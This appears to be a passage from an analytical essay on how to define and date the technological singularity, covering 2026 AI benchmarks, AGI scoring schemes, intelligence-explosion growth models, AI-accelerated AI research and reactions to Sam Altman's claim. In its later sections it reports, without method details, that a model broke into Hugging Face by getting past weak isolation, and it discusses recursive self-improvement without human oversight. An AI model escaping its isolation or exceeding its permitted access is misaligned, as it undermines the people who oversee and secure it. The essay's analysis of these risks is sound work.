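*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collects 50 unpublished calculations from current research in theoretical physics. A typical one would take a world expert about a day or less, and no physicist could attempt more than a fraction of them. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got 49 right, for an average of under $3 each. Chandra and colleagues conclude that some models may already be better than the best human researchers at concrete calculations.

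You, Ke and colleagues (2026), in *FrontierPhysics*, gave the same model 56 complete research projects that physicists had built from their own past work. The model had to review the literature, choose a method, carry out the research and write a paper. It passed in 23.2% of its attempts, and the best of the 22 models tested, Claude Opus 5.5, passed in 27.4%. When physicists reviewed GPT-6 Astra's failures, they found that it seldom lacked knowledge of physics and more often reasoned carelessly, for example by checking a result with a method that relied on the same mistaken assumption.

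The two results are compatible, because calculation comes late in a research project, after someone has found a question worth asking. Chandra and colleagues say that, in their experience, current models lack physicists' "taste" in problems and are not good at switching to an easier question when the first proves too hard. Whether machines have passed the human level in physics therefore depends on what counts as physics, since they have passed it in calculation but apparently not in research.

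Even the second half of that verdict depends on how much time people get. The original projects took the physicists an average of about 270 days each, though not of full-time work, while the models had at most ten hours per attempt. A physicist with the same ten hours might well do worse than 27%. Whether a machine is at the human level can therefore depend on the length of time over which we compare it with people.

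Language models are also uneven in abilities that most adults take for granted. Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that tests AI models, had them control a simulated humanoid robot in ten household and industrial tasks. Results in such tests depend heavily on the equipment the models are given. Anthropic found in July that models mostly failed when they had to drive a robot's joints themselves, but could complete real tasks when they supervised a controller that had already learned to move the robot. The company concluded that even the most advanced models could not yet control a humanoid robot without such a controller.

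Just before the US midterm elections, McQue (2026) reported for NPR, in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, that chatbots were getting facts about voting wrong that any careful adult could look up. Less than a month earlier, OpenAI had released its proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which specialists had been unable to settle for over twenty years.

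### First, last or average

Because machines' abilities are so uneven, anyone who defines the singularity by ability has to decide which abilities must exceed the human level. A definition that requires only one is too broad, because the singularity would then have happened long ago. Electronic computers were faster than any person at arithmetic in the 1940s, and Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997.

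Good required a machine to surpass people in *all* intellectual activities, so his definition is met only when it surpasses them in the last one. This excludes trivial cases, and the machines of 2026 clearly do not qualify. But it may put the date too late. By the time a machine surpassed people at its weakest skill, it would be far better than them at the others, and those skills might already have transformed human life. A machine that could cure every disease but wrote poor sonnets would not meet Good's definition. Kendiukhov similarly notes that an AI could be better than people at developing AI while still being less intelligent than they are in general.

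Bostrom's definition requires a machine to outperform humans in "virtually all domains", so a machine could meet it without writing better sonnets than people do. This is a sensible compromise, but it leaves open how many exceptions to allow and whether they can include anything important. Physics research would surely be too big an exception, though musical judgement perhaps would not.

It also matters which human the machine has to beat. Good's definition refers to the cleverest person at each activity, while many tests compare the machine with someone more ordinary. ARC-AGI-3, for example, is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games whose rules and goals the player has to work out. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that on 96% of the levels, the model needed fewer actions than the median person tested. That is strong evidence that the model is better than the typical person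 at this kind of puzzle, but weaker evidence that it is better than the best person.

If Good was right that the step from an ordinary mind to a genius is small, this difference would soon stop mattering. There is some evidence for his view in mathematics, where machines went from low scores on hard problems to proving famous conjectures within about two years. There is none yet in robotics, because machines have not reached the level of an ordinary adult.

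### Scoring general intelligence

Hendrycks and colleagues made the most detailed attempt to quantify human-level ability. They define artificial general intelligence, or AGI, as an AI whose thinking is at least as versatile and skilled as a well-educated adult's. To decide which abilities to include, they use the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human abilities that psychologists developed from over a century of test results. The theory treats two tests as measures of a shared ability when people who do well on one also tend to do well on the other.

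The method divides intelligence into ten broad abilities worth ten points each. It splits each ability into narrower ones, which have their own tasks adapted from human tests. A grader gives the AI these tasks and adds up the points, and a score of 100% means AGI.

| Ability (out of 10) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
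| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

The scores are more than a year old, and GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 suggest that a newer model would do better at on-the-spot reasoning. But the zeros for storing memories show why Hendrycks and colleagues recommend looking at the whole profile. They write that a model that scored 90% overall but zero for storing memories would have a form of amnesia.

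Critics have focused on the total score. In *From Checklists to Clusters*, Reynolds (2025) imagines a system that scores 90% on speed and zero on storing memories. It still earns nine points for speed, but Reynolds doubts that a system that cannot retain anything new is generally intelligent.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, proposes a different way to combine the scores. An ordinary average lets a strength make up for a weakness, and he replaces it with a family of averages:

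Mₚ = ((s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ) / n)^(1/p)

Each s is the score for one ability, and p sets how far high scores can make up for low ones. When p is 1, the formula gives the ordinary average. As p falls, low scores count for more. For a machine with scores of 90 and 10 on two abilities, the result is 50 when p is 1, about 30 when p is close to 0, and 18 when p is −1. Fourati's final score averages these results over all values of p from −1 to 1. On this measure, GPT-5 drops to 24% and GPT-4 to 7%.

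Fourati's objection to simple averaging is a good one, but his replacement is also partly arbitrary. A single zero score makes the average zero when p is 0 or less, so he replaces zeros with a tiny positive number. With ten abilities and one zero, choosing a number ten times smaller would cut the average at p = 0 by about a fifth. The range of p is also a choice, just as equal weights were. GPT-5 is therefore 57% or 24% of the way to AGI depending on how the scores are averaged, and no experiment could show which figure is right.

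Another difficulty is that today's models partly make up for their lack of long-term memory by keeping huge amounts of text in working memory. Hendrycks and colleagues call this a "contortion" that gives a brittle illusion of generality, and expect it to fail on tasks that need weeks of accumulated context. That is a fair warning about such models, but a machine that kept excellent notes instead of remembering might still outdo everyone at research. The singularity depends on whether machines surpass us at the activities that shape the world, and they need not have the same mental faculties as we do to achieve that.

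The score has a clear advantage over looser definitions because it fixes the list of abilities in advance, so nobody can later narrow the list to what a particular system does well (*Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, 2026). The same paper finds it unclear whether a machine may wait for a person to prompt it. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that two graders could also award different scores, because people have to judge many of the tasks.

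Even a machine that scored 100% would not meet Good's definition or Bostrom's, because it would only match a highly proficient adult. Another framework, "Levels of AGI", has several grades instead of one threshold. According to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), it separates how well a system performs from how wide a range of tasks it covers. This describes progress better than a single number, but anyone who wants to date the singularity still has to choose a grade.

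### Testing a machine that is better than its examiners

Ordinary tests become less informative as machines approach the maximum score. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 and 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath. Scores like these show that a model has reached the level of the test, but not how far its ability extends beyond that level. Applying Good's definition requires that information, because a machine must *far* surpass us to meet it.

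Examiners also make mistakes. Chandra and colleagues at first marked several more of GPT-6 Astra's answers wrong, then found in each case that the error was in the human expert's solution. They could find these errors because the experts could recheck a calculation once they had reason to doubt it. A superhuman plan for running an economy would be much harder to check.

Some subjects avoid this problem. Chess ratings have no maximum, and programs earn them by playing each other, so we know that the best programs far surpass every human even though no human can judge all their moves. In mathematics, a proof checker such as Lean can verify a proof that nobody yet understands. Elsewhere, observers would have to wait for results, such as whether the patients recovered or the bridge stayed up. They might eventually agree, but only some time after machines had passed the threshold.

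### Thresholds that companies already use

AI companies define levels of ability to decide which safeguards a new model needs. They set these thresholds for particular dangerous skills, not for general intelligence.

OpenAI judged that GPT-6 Astra met its "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, partly because the model can find and exploit software flaws that nobody has yet fixed. The company also ran two tests of whether models can turn known flaws into working attacks, and GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on one and 42.4% on the other. If the threshold were 50%, the model would have passed one test and failed the other, which is a reason to rely on several tests and expert judgement.

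Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. The lower one concerns known weapons, and the company already treated Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached it. The higher one concerns novel weapons, and in November 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed it. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, published that month, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed but doubted that such tests would catch a sudden jump in ability in advance.

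His doubt is a bigger problem for safety than for the ability criterion. A company needs to know that a dangerous ability is coming before it trains or releases the model, whereas the criterion can be applied after machines have passed the required level. But if tests can miss a jump in one well-studied skill, a threshold covering nearly every skill would be even harder to monitor, and people might learn that machines had crossed it only from what the machines did next.

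These thresholds are usable because each one concerns a specific skill and a specific harm, and a named company has to decide whether it has been met and act on that decision. "Exceeds human intelligence" has none of these features. A workable version of that criterion would probably need a fixed list of important activities, a stated group of human experts for each, equal time and tools for the machine and the experts, and a rule for how many exceptions to allow. These choices would be partly arbitrary, but people could make them in advance, and two observers who accepted them could then usually agree on whether a machine met the criterion.

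### What the programming criterion would add

If two machines far surpassed every human at every intellectual activity, both would be ultraintelligent by Good's definition, even if engineers had written all the rules of one by hand and training had produced the other. There is no reason to think that the handwritten one would change the world less. So once we know how able a machine is, knowing where its rules came from does not help us decide whether the singularity has happened.

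In 1962 Good recalled a cliché from early meetings on computing, that a computer would do "only what it is programmed to do" unless it broke down. He thought this was becoming less convincing now that computers could play draughts and prove simple theorems, sometimes better than their programmers would have done. One such proof showed that if a triangle has two equal sides, OA and OB, then the angles at A and B are also equal. It compared the triangle AOB with its mirror image, BOA, which matches it exactly.

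In a note to the same essay, Good observed that people tend to say a machine has made a judgement when its designers and programmers do not fully understand the logic of its decision. He therefore believed that machines were already going beyond what their programmers would have thought of, but he placed the turning point years ahead, when a machine would be clever enough to design a better one.

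How a machine gets its rules may still help explain how it becomes so able. Good suspected that programming alone might not be enough, and that people might have to train a machine much as they bring up a baby. Language models support his suspicion, since nobody has written rules by hand that can do what they do. But training is then a means of reaching the threshold, and people were already using it in the 1950s.

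Equally able machines could also differ in whether they do what their makers intend, and that difference might decide whether people survive. Good left it out of his definition and addressed it in his proviso about docility.

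## Definitions by self-improvement and speed of change

Good cared about the ultraintelligent machine mainly because he thought it would set off an intelligence explosion. The growth criterion defines the singularity by this runaway process, or by a runaway pace of technological change in general, rather than by the level of ability that sets it off.

### How the feedback is supposed to work

Better computers have always helped engineers design better computers, but the engineers stayed much the same. In Good's intelligence explosion, the designer improves too. Suppose people build a machine that is 10% better at designing machines than they are, and it designs a successor that is 10% better than itself. If each new machine does the same, the 49th will be over 100 times as good a designer as the people who built the first.

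The philosopher David Chalmers gave this reasoning its best-known form in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010). He used "AI" for a machine at the human level, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for one as far beyond that human as the human is beyond a mouse. His argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
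3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
4. Therefore, there will be AI++.

Each premise includes the condition "absent defeaters", which covers wars, other disasters and a decision not to build such machines. The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise or expect a defeater.

Chalmers supported the second premise partly by pointing to machine learning. He thought that if people produced a human-level AI that way, they could probably soon improve the learning algorithm and get AI+. Walsh objects in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016) that this confuses being good at a task with being able to get better at it. A system might learn to prove theorems or recognise speech without learning anything about how to improve learning algorithms. Walsh pointed out that deep learning had greatly improved speech recognition, but that every improvement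 to deep learning itself had come from human effort. That was a fair description of 2016, but it no longer holds in 2026, when language models do much of the work of developing their successors.

The third premise depends on the gains continuing. Chalmers assumed that a more intelligent system would be better at designing intelligent systems by at least a proportionate amount, so that each generation could improve on the last by a similar percentage. This assumption doesn't limit how long each generation takes, so the "soon after" in the premise needs separate support. If the first generation took a year and each later one took twice as long as the one before, the first ten would take over a thousand years. The machines would still improve without limit, but too slowly to be called an explosion.

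### When the pace of change is itself the singularity

Ray Kurzweil defines the singularity as the period when technological change becomes fast enough to transform human life irreversibly. His definition does not depend on a machine that redesigns itself. Under his "law of accelerating returns", people have used each generation of technology throughout history to build the next one faster.

In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Kurzweil predicted human-level AI by about 2029 and a singularity in 2045 in which people and computers essentially merge. According to *Frankenstein has left the laboratory, says the man selling Frankensteins*, an article on Altman's claim, Kurzweil expects devices implanted in the 2030s to connect the human brain to remote computers, expanding our intelligence "a millionfold" by 2045. Kurzweil's singularity would therefore change people as well as machines, whereas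 Good's explosion would leave people far behind.

Kurzweil's curves rise smoothly through 2045. He chose that year because he expected the machine intelligence created in it to be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence in 2005. Another round number, such as a million, would have given an earlier date on the same curve. So Kurzweil describes the singularity by the pace of change but uses a level of machine intelligence to date it. Any definition based on smooth acceleration needs a threshold like this to give a date.

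### Three kinds of growth

A short equation separates growth that runs away from growth that merely continues:

dI/dt = k × I^(1+e)

Here, I is the intelligence of the best machines on some scale, t is time in years, and k sets the initial rate of growth. The number e determines how the percentage growth rate changes as machines improve. If e is zero, I grows by the same percentage every year. If e is positive, smarter machines raise the percentage. If e is negative, the percentage falls because progress gets harder faster than the machines get better at making it.

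Suppose I starts at 1 and k is 0.1, so growth begins at 10% a year. The solution is I = (1 − ekt)^(−1/e) when e is not zero, and the ordinary exponential curve when e is zero.

| Years from the start | e = 0.5 | e = 0 | e = −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 4 | 2.7 | 2.25 |
| 15 | 16 | 4.5 | 3.1 |
| 19 | 400 | 6.7 | 3.8 |
| 20 | Infinite | 7.4 | 4 |

The time I takes to double explains the difference. When e is 0.5, the first doubling takes 5.9 years, the next 4.1 and the next 2.9. Each takes about 71% as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit into 20 years and I becomes infinite, which is a singularity in the mathematical sense. When e is zero, every doubling takes 6.9 years, so I never becomes infinite. When e is −0.5, the first doubling takes 8.3 years, the second takes 11.7, and they keep getting longer, so I never becomes infinite in this case either.

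Kendiukhov calls this the "strong singularity", in which machine intelligence approaches infinity in finite time. In his simplest model, human engineers improve machines at a steady exponential rate until the machines match them, and then the machines take over the engineering. He estimates a median of about ten years from 2020 for the first phase. Growth then follows the equation above with e equal to 1, and intelligence becomes infinite 2.2 years later. He presents these figures as an illustration, because nobody can accurately measure the starting gap between machines and people.

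Intelligence can double faster and faster without reaching a strong singularity. Kendiukhov also considers a weaker feedback, in which the percentage growth rate rises with the logarithm of intelligence, and attributes this kind of growth to Kurzweil. Successive doubling times then shrink roughly as 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, and their sum has no upper limit. Intelligence would eventually exceed any exponential curve but still be finite on every date.

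Kendiukhov prefers the strong definition because infinite intelligence would pass any threshold, which avoids arguments about where to set one. He also says that a strong singularity would imply every other kind. That is true of definitions based on ability, but an infinitely capable machine might still obey orders and so fail to meet the control criterion. He accepts that real machines could never reach infinity, and treats the infinity as a sign that the system is about to change its behaviour, which is the more useful idea. On this view, the event to look for is the change from steady to self-accelerating growth, when e rises above zero.

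That change could be very hard to see at first. If e were 0.05, the equation's value would become infinite after 200 years, but after five years it would be less than 1% above that of the steady exponential. Kendiukhov likewise notes that we cannot infer from today's growth rate which kind of growth will follow once machines do the engineering. If machines took over that work gradually, however, progress might start to rise above its old trend while people were still more able overall.

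### Walsh's quibbles about exponential growth

Many people who predict a singularity expect only exponential growth, which, as Walsh points out, has no mathematical singularity. Every stretch of an exponential curve also has the same shape, apart from its scale, so the year in which the curve seems to "take off" usually depends on how the graph was drawn.

He adds that the shape of the curve depends on how we measure intelligence. On a logarithmic scale, exponential growth is a straight line. Walsh calls these two points "quibbles", but the one about scales is serious because it applies even to the strong singularity. If e is 0.5 and we give each machine a score of 1 − 1/√I, the score starts at 0 and rises by exactly 0.05 a year until it reaches 1 after 20 years. On this scale, the same machines show steady progress.

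The growth criterion therefore requires a quantity with natural units, such as economic output, the time it takes to design a chip, or the computation needed to reach a given result. Intelligence has no such unit. Walsh assumes that an appropriate scale can be found, and defines the singularity as the point where a machine becomes able to redesign itself and its intelligence begins to grow exponentially on that scale.

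### Whether improvement gets harder

Walsh expected machines to surpass human intelligence within 30 or 40 years, but doubted that a runaway increase in their intelligence would follow. One of his reasons was diminishing returns, which could let a machine improve itself forever without passing a fixed limit. If the first improvement adds 0.5 to an intelligence of 1, and each later one adds half as much as the one before, the total never reaches 2. The same halving series produces a singularity when it applies to the time each doubling takes instead of the size of each gain.

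The subject can also become harder as knowledge grows. Walsh quotes Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and Mark Greaves, who called this the "complexity brake" because a deeper understanding of natural systems, including the mind, requires ever more specialised knowledge and more complicated theories. Some people argue that theoretical physics faces the same problem.

The philosopher David Thorstad developed the case further in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024). He argues that singularity theorists make an extraordinary claim about growth without giving enough evidence for it. Good ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. His main example comes from economists who found that the number of transistors on a computer chip kept doubling about every two years, but that by the 2010s each doubling took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Thorstad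 also argues that an explosion needs every input to keep up, so one slow step can hold back the rest. He adds that huge increases in computing power have often produced only modest gains in performance, as in chess, where exponentially more computing power brought roughly steady gains in rating.

In the chess example, whether returns diminished depends on whether we measure ability by Elo rating or by the odds of winning. Under the Elo formula, each additional 400 points multiplies those odds by ten, so a steady rise in rating is an exponential rise in the odds.

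The chip example is better evidence, but it supports a slowdown only if the supply of researchers grows slowly. At one doubling every two years, chips became more than a million times denser between the early 1970s and the mid-2010s. If the researchers had been programs running on those chips, their number could have grown enormously, while the number needed for each doubling grew only 18-fold. Progress would then have sped up even though ideas were getting harder to find. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson similarly argued in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that AI software had improved so much for the research effort put into it that machines doing the research might well accelerate progress despite diminishing returns.

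Their reply is strongest where research needs only thought. Chip designers also need factories, and AI researchers need computers to test their ideas, and a cleverer program does not by itself provide more of either. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, discusses a related difficulty, which is that some improvements to AI software help only when the amount of computation is large. In his invented example, a technique makes a training run 1.1 times as efficient when the run uses 10²⁰ operations, but four times as efficient at 10²⁵. Part of the apparent gain from better software then comes from bigger computers, which an explosion in software alone would not bring. Davidson concludes that this counts against an explosion, but probably only slightly, because companies are likely to measure progress every few months, during which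 the size of training runs changes little. He is guessing about how they measure it, and he asks them to publish the data that would settle the matter.

### How much AI speeds up AI research in 2026

Most of the recent improvement in AI has come from better methods rather than more computing power. Ho and colleagues, in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), estimated that methods become about six times as efficient each year, so a developer can match last year's result with about a sixth of the computation. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years, and that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. This matters for the growth criterion because machines can improve methods without anyone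 having to build a factory. But Kaplan also calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

People could also be responsible for fast progress, however, so it is not evidence of self-improvement. The best evidence on who is responsible comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), a small team spent 11 weeks examining internal data on Anthropic's models, computing power and staff, and interviewed about 15 employees. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, at least on well-defined tasks, and were confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change. They tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI, though other causes had probably mattered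 more in late 2025.

The estimate of a doubling is uncertain. Lorica reports that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace, depending on how one analyses the tests, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping its competitors, and much of that evidence was ambiguous. Outsiders therefore have to trust that the redacted evidence supports the conclusion at least as well as the published evidence.

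Cotra (2026), who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence, calculates in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* what a doubling in the pace of progress would imply about the researchers. Suppose, in round numbers, that computing power for training grows fourfold a year and methods improve sixfold. Overall ability, measured by the computation it would have taken with the old methods, then grows 24-fold a year. At twice that pace, it would grow 24 × 24 = 576-fold a year. Computing power still contributes only a factor of four, so methods must improve 144-fold in one year, which would have taken nearly 2.8 years at the old pace.

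Better methods in turn come from researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and progress is proportional to the square root of their product, then improving methods 2.8 times as fast without more computing power requires 2.8², or about 8, times as much work from the researchers. Cotra first estimates 4 to 9 times, then raises this to about 10 because faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner. According to her, Anthropic staff say informally that they are getting about 12 times as much done. She compares a tenfold increase to giving each researcher ten days of work for every calendar day, which would help a company more than hiring ten times as many people.

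The agreement between 10 and 12 is less impressive than it looks, because the squaring magnifies any error in the original estimate. With the same round numbers, METR's lowest estimate, 1.1, would require the researchers to get only about 1.4 times as much done, while its highest, 2.9, would require about 19 times as much. People are also poor judges of how much a tool has sped them up.

Even so, machines are clearly helping to develop better machines, which is the first step in Good's feedback. It is harder to tell whether the feedback strengthens itself. A single doubling of the pace would only put progress on a steeper exponential curve, as if k had risen from 0.1 to 0.2 with e still at zero. A runaway would require each acceleration to cause another.

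An earlier acceleration in AI progress can be explained without self-improvement. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index of AI ability began to rise about 90% faster in April 2024, roughly when models trained to reason at length arrived and the emphasis on reinforcement learning grew. METR's baseline runs from March 2024 to October 2025, so the later doubling came on top of an already fast pace.

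Some evidence does point towards further acceleration. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement), Mowshowitz (2026) reports that METR saw no clear bottleneck or strong diminishing returns so far. This is the most direct evidence against Walsh's and Thorstad's expectations, but it covers one company over about a year, and Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. Cotra writes that a naive extrapolation of compounding progress would lead to superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz considers the outlook grim but lists reasons this might not happen, such as an error in the estimates, an unexpected bottleneck, or a decision by companies or governments to stop.

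### A threshold for acceleration

Anthropic uses something like the growth criterion in its safety policy. According to Cotra, the policy's threshold is met when progress runs at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to AI research, and AI is plausibly the cause. Unlike the mathematical definitions, this threshold can be met, and it distinguishes acceleration driven by machines from acceleration that people bring about in other ways.

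Observers nevertheless disagreed about whether Anthropic had met the threshold. In a filing to investors, the company said that it "may imminently meet" it, while Cotra thought it already had. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which considered the models Anthropic had in mid-July, agreed with the company that the risk of catastrophe had been low, but found it plausible that the models had crossed an early warning threshold. These disputes are over months, so the threshold can be dated much more precisely than most definitions of the singularity allow.

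More measurements might narrow the disagreement. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies publish the share of their AI research that AI performs. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has published how far the prediction loss of his company's models has fallen, and suggested that companies agree not to pass certain levels until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan responded with Anthropic's figures. But loss measures only the stage in which a model learns to predict text, so it would not show an acceleration from reinforcement learning.

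A doubling in the pace of AI progress is an early warning rather than a turning point in history. If the pace doubled once and then held steady, AI would reach in five years what it would otherwise have reached in ten. That could be very important, but it would be no reason to call the date of the doubling the singularity. The growth criterion is relevant to the largest hopes and fears only if the acceleration continues, and nobody can know that on the day it begins.

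### Altman's claim that the singularity has arrived

The public argument about the singularity in the summer of 2026 began before METR's findings were available. On 25 July, the podcast *Relentless* published an interview in which Sam Altman said, "We are now, like, in the singularity." He said he and his colleagues used to talk about this moment over lunch without taking it very seriously, and he expected it to be hugely positive for the world. OpenAI had disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face days before. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and has long warned about AI, wrote "We are in the Singularity" in reply to a post that listed the break-in among recent advances.

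ABC News defined the singularity as the point where AI can improve itself, setting off rapid progress that "may prove difficult to fully control". This combines the growth criterion with a weak form of the control criterion, and the two require different evidence. A machine that breaks into a company is evidence about control, but it doesn't show that machines are improving themselves. Researchers could also use AI to speed up their work for years without any such break-in.

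Altman had described the singularity quite differently a year earlier. In *The Gentle Singularity*, a June 2025 blog post, he argued that people were already past the event horizon but that the change would come gradually, with each astonishing new ability soon becoming routine. He called the help AI gave AI researchers a "larval" form of self-improvement. He also wrote that exponential progress always looks vertical ahead and flat behind, even though the curve is smooth. That is a sensible description of exponential growth, but it makes his later remark harder to defend, because on a smooth curve July 2026 was no more "the moment" than June 2025. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) observes in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* that each new ability could then count as another sign that the transformation has arrived.

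Several experts responded to Altman. Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter wrote the University of Sydney's *Are we in the AI 'singularity'?* (2026), Quiroz-Gutierrez interviewed Brian Jackson of the Info-Tech Research Group, and Live Science's *Elon Musk and Sam Altman claim we've reached the AI singularity* collected more replies. The Jerusalem Post's *Sam Altman claims AI singularity reached, Technion expert says it is possible* reported that an expert at the Technion in Israel was more sympathetic.

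| Who | Test | Nearest criterion | Has it happened? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Riemer and Peter | AI exceeds human intelligence and repeatedly improves itself | Ability and growth | No |
| Jackson | People lose control, and AI sets its own goals and can sustain itself | Control | No |
| Gary Marcus, psychologist | AI can do anything a human expert can, and much more | Ability | No |
| Anil Seth, neuroscientist | AI is good at everything and changes everything | Ability | No |
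| Technion expert | AI produces better results than people can | Ability | Possibly |

The four who said no used different tests, so their agreement supports any one definition less than it seems to. Even if all four were right about the facts, a future machine could meet Marcus's test but not Jackson's, for example by surpassing every expert while remaining under control.

Riemer and Peter argue that today's models cannot make themselves smarter, because their parameters are fixed once training ends. The model that broke into Hugging Face, for example, learned nothing from doing so. Riemer and Peter accept that models help to produce training data and write code, but only as part of a process that people start. This is correct, but Good's feedback requires machines to design better successors, not to change while they are running. A model with fixed parameters can help to design those successors.

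The people in the loop limit how fast it can run. If machines did a share *a* of the work instantly and people did the rest at their usual speed, research would go 1/(1 − *a*) times as fast. With half the work automated, it would go twice as fast, and with 90% automated, ten times as fast. The speed-up grows without limit as *a* approaches 1. The formula is too simple, since machines take time and experiments cannot be instant. But it shows why automating the last few tasks that people keep for themselves could turn fast progress into runaway progress.

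It also answers an objection from Jon Crowcroft, a computer scientist at Cambridge. He told Live Science that people had used tools to make better tools since the age of flint, and in computing since the first compilers, the programs that translate code into machine instructions. The growth criterion would be trivial if it counted every such use. But a compiler does only a small part of the work, and people do the rest. Crowcroft thought that AI which improves mainly through AI's own work was "slowly arriving".

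Riemer and Peter add that the machines "are doing exactly what we built them to do, extremely fast". They mean this to be reassuring, and it does answer the film version of the singularity, but it is not an objection to the growth criterion. If engineers told a machine to design a better machine, and told each successor to do the same, every machine in an intelligence explosion would be doing what people had built it to do. The explosion could still leave human intelligence far behind without meeting the programming criterion.

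The critics' case about ability was well supported in July, though some of their evidence soon went out of date. Live Science noted that the best model scored 30.2% on a test of learning unfamiliar skills, where people score close to 100%. GPT-6 Astra has since come close to a perfect score on ARC-AGI-3. Marcus and the researcher Miles Brundage had drawn up ten tasks that an AI should do at least as well as the best experts before it counts even as AGI. One is making scientific discoveries worthy of a Nobel prize, and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis arguably ranks with those. Another is writing screenplays good enough for an Oscar. Marcus requires success at more than one or two of the tasks, and AI's abilities are still uneven, which is a good reason to say that it has not met his test. Riemer and Peter object to the test itself, because they think human and machine intelligence can't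 be compared on a single scale. If they are right, that is also a problem for their own two-part definition.

The break-in itself was poor evidence for Altman's claim. Jackson pointed out that the models were pursuing a task that people had set, and that OpenAI could still shut them down. Crowcroft blamed badly designed isolation, a familiar problem in computer security. Getting past weak isolation does not prove that the models were exceptionally intelligent, though they did have to find a way through it.

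Seth made the most general objection. An exponential curve looks steep ahead and flat behind from every point on it, so feeling that we are at a critical point is not evidence that we are. He concluded that we could recognise the singularity only in hindsight. Altman starts from the same premise about the curve in *The Gentle Singularity*, so the two disagree less about the growth than about what to call it. But Seth's conclusion holds only if growth is exponential. If each doubling takes less time than the last, different parts of the curve no longer look alike, and people could measure the change as it happened. METR's finding gives some reason to look for such a pattern, though one acceleration is not enough to establish it.

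Altman also had a commercial interest in his claim, as Crowcroft suggested when he dismissed such talk as hype. In an opinion piece for the German research centre DFKI, Dengel called OpenAI one of the companies pushing AI development hardest and warned against making the singularity a matter of business. Altman's interest doesn't make him wrong, and he knew more than his critics about what AI was doing inside OpenAI, but he offered no measurement that others could check.

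### When people act as if it had arrived

Even a mistaken claim about the singularity can have large effects. Jedlička bases his idea of a "social singularity" on the sociological principle that people respond to a situation as they interpret it. If enough customers believe a healthy bank is about to fail, they will withdraw their money and cause it to fail. Similarly, a society that treats the technological singularity as "already under way", or bound to happen, may change its institutions accordingly.

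He sets a fairly high standard. The response has to be powerful enough to redirect how people develop, use or govern AI, so protests and delays to new laws are not enough. Investors and governments that expect a runaway may speed it up by spending more to win the race. Frightened citizens may instead force a halt, and the prediction would then have helped to prevent the runaway.

There were signs of both in 2026. Companies kept spending heavily on more capable models, while the head of Anthropic called for a slower pace and Pachocki proposed common limits on future models. Kaplan wrote that people must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight, so fear of runaway self-improvement was already affecting how the people closest to the technology planned their work. These plans had not yet redirected the industry as Jedlička's definition requires.

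But a social singularity could happen without a technological one. If every country banned advanced AI because people wrongly believed that a runaway had begun, the ban would meet Jedlička's conditions, even though no machine had surpassed us or started to improve itself. Altman's remark would then have helped cause a turning point in history even though it was false about the machines.
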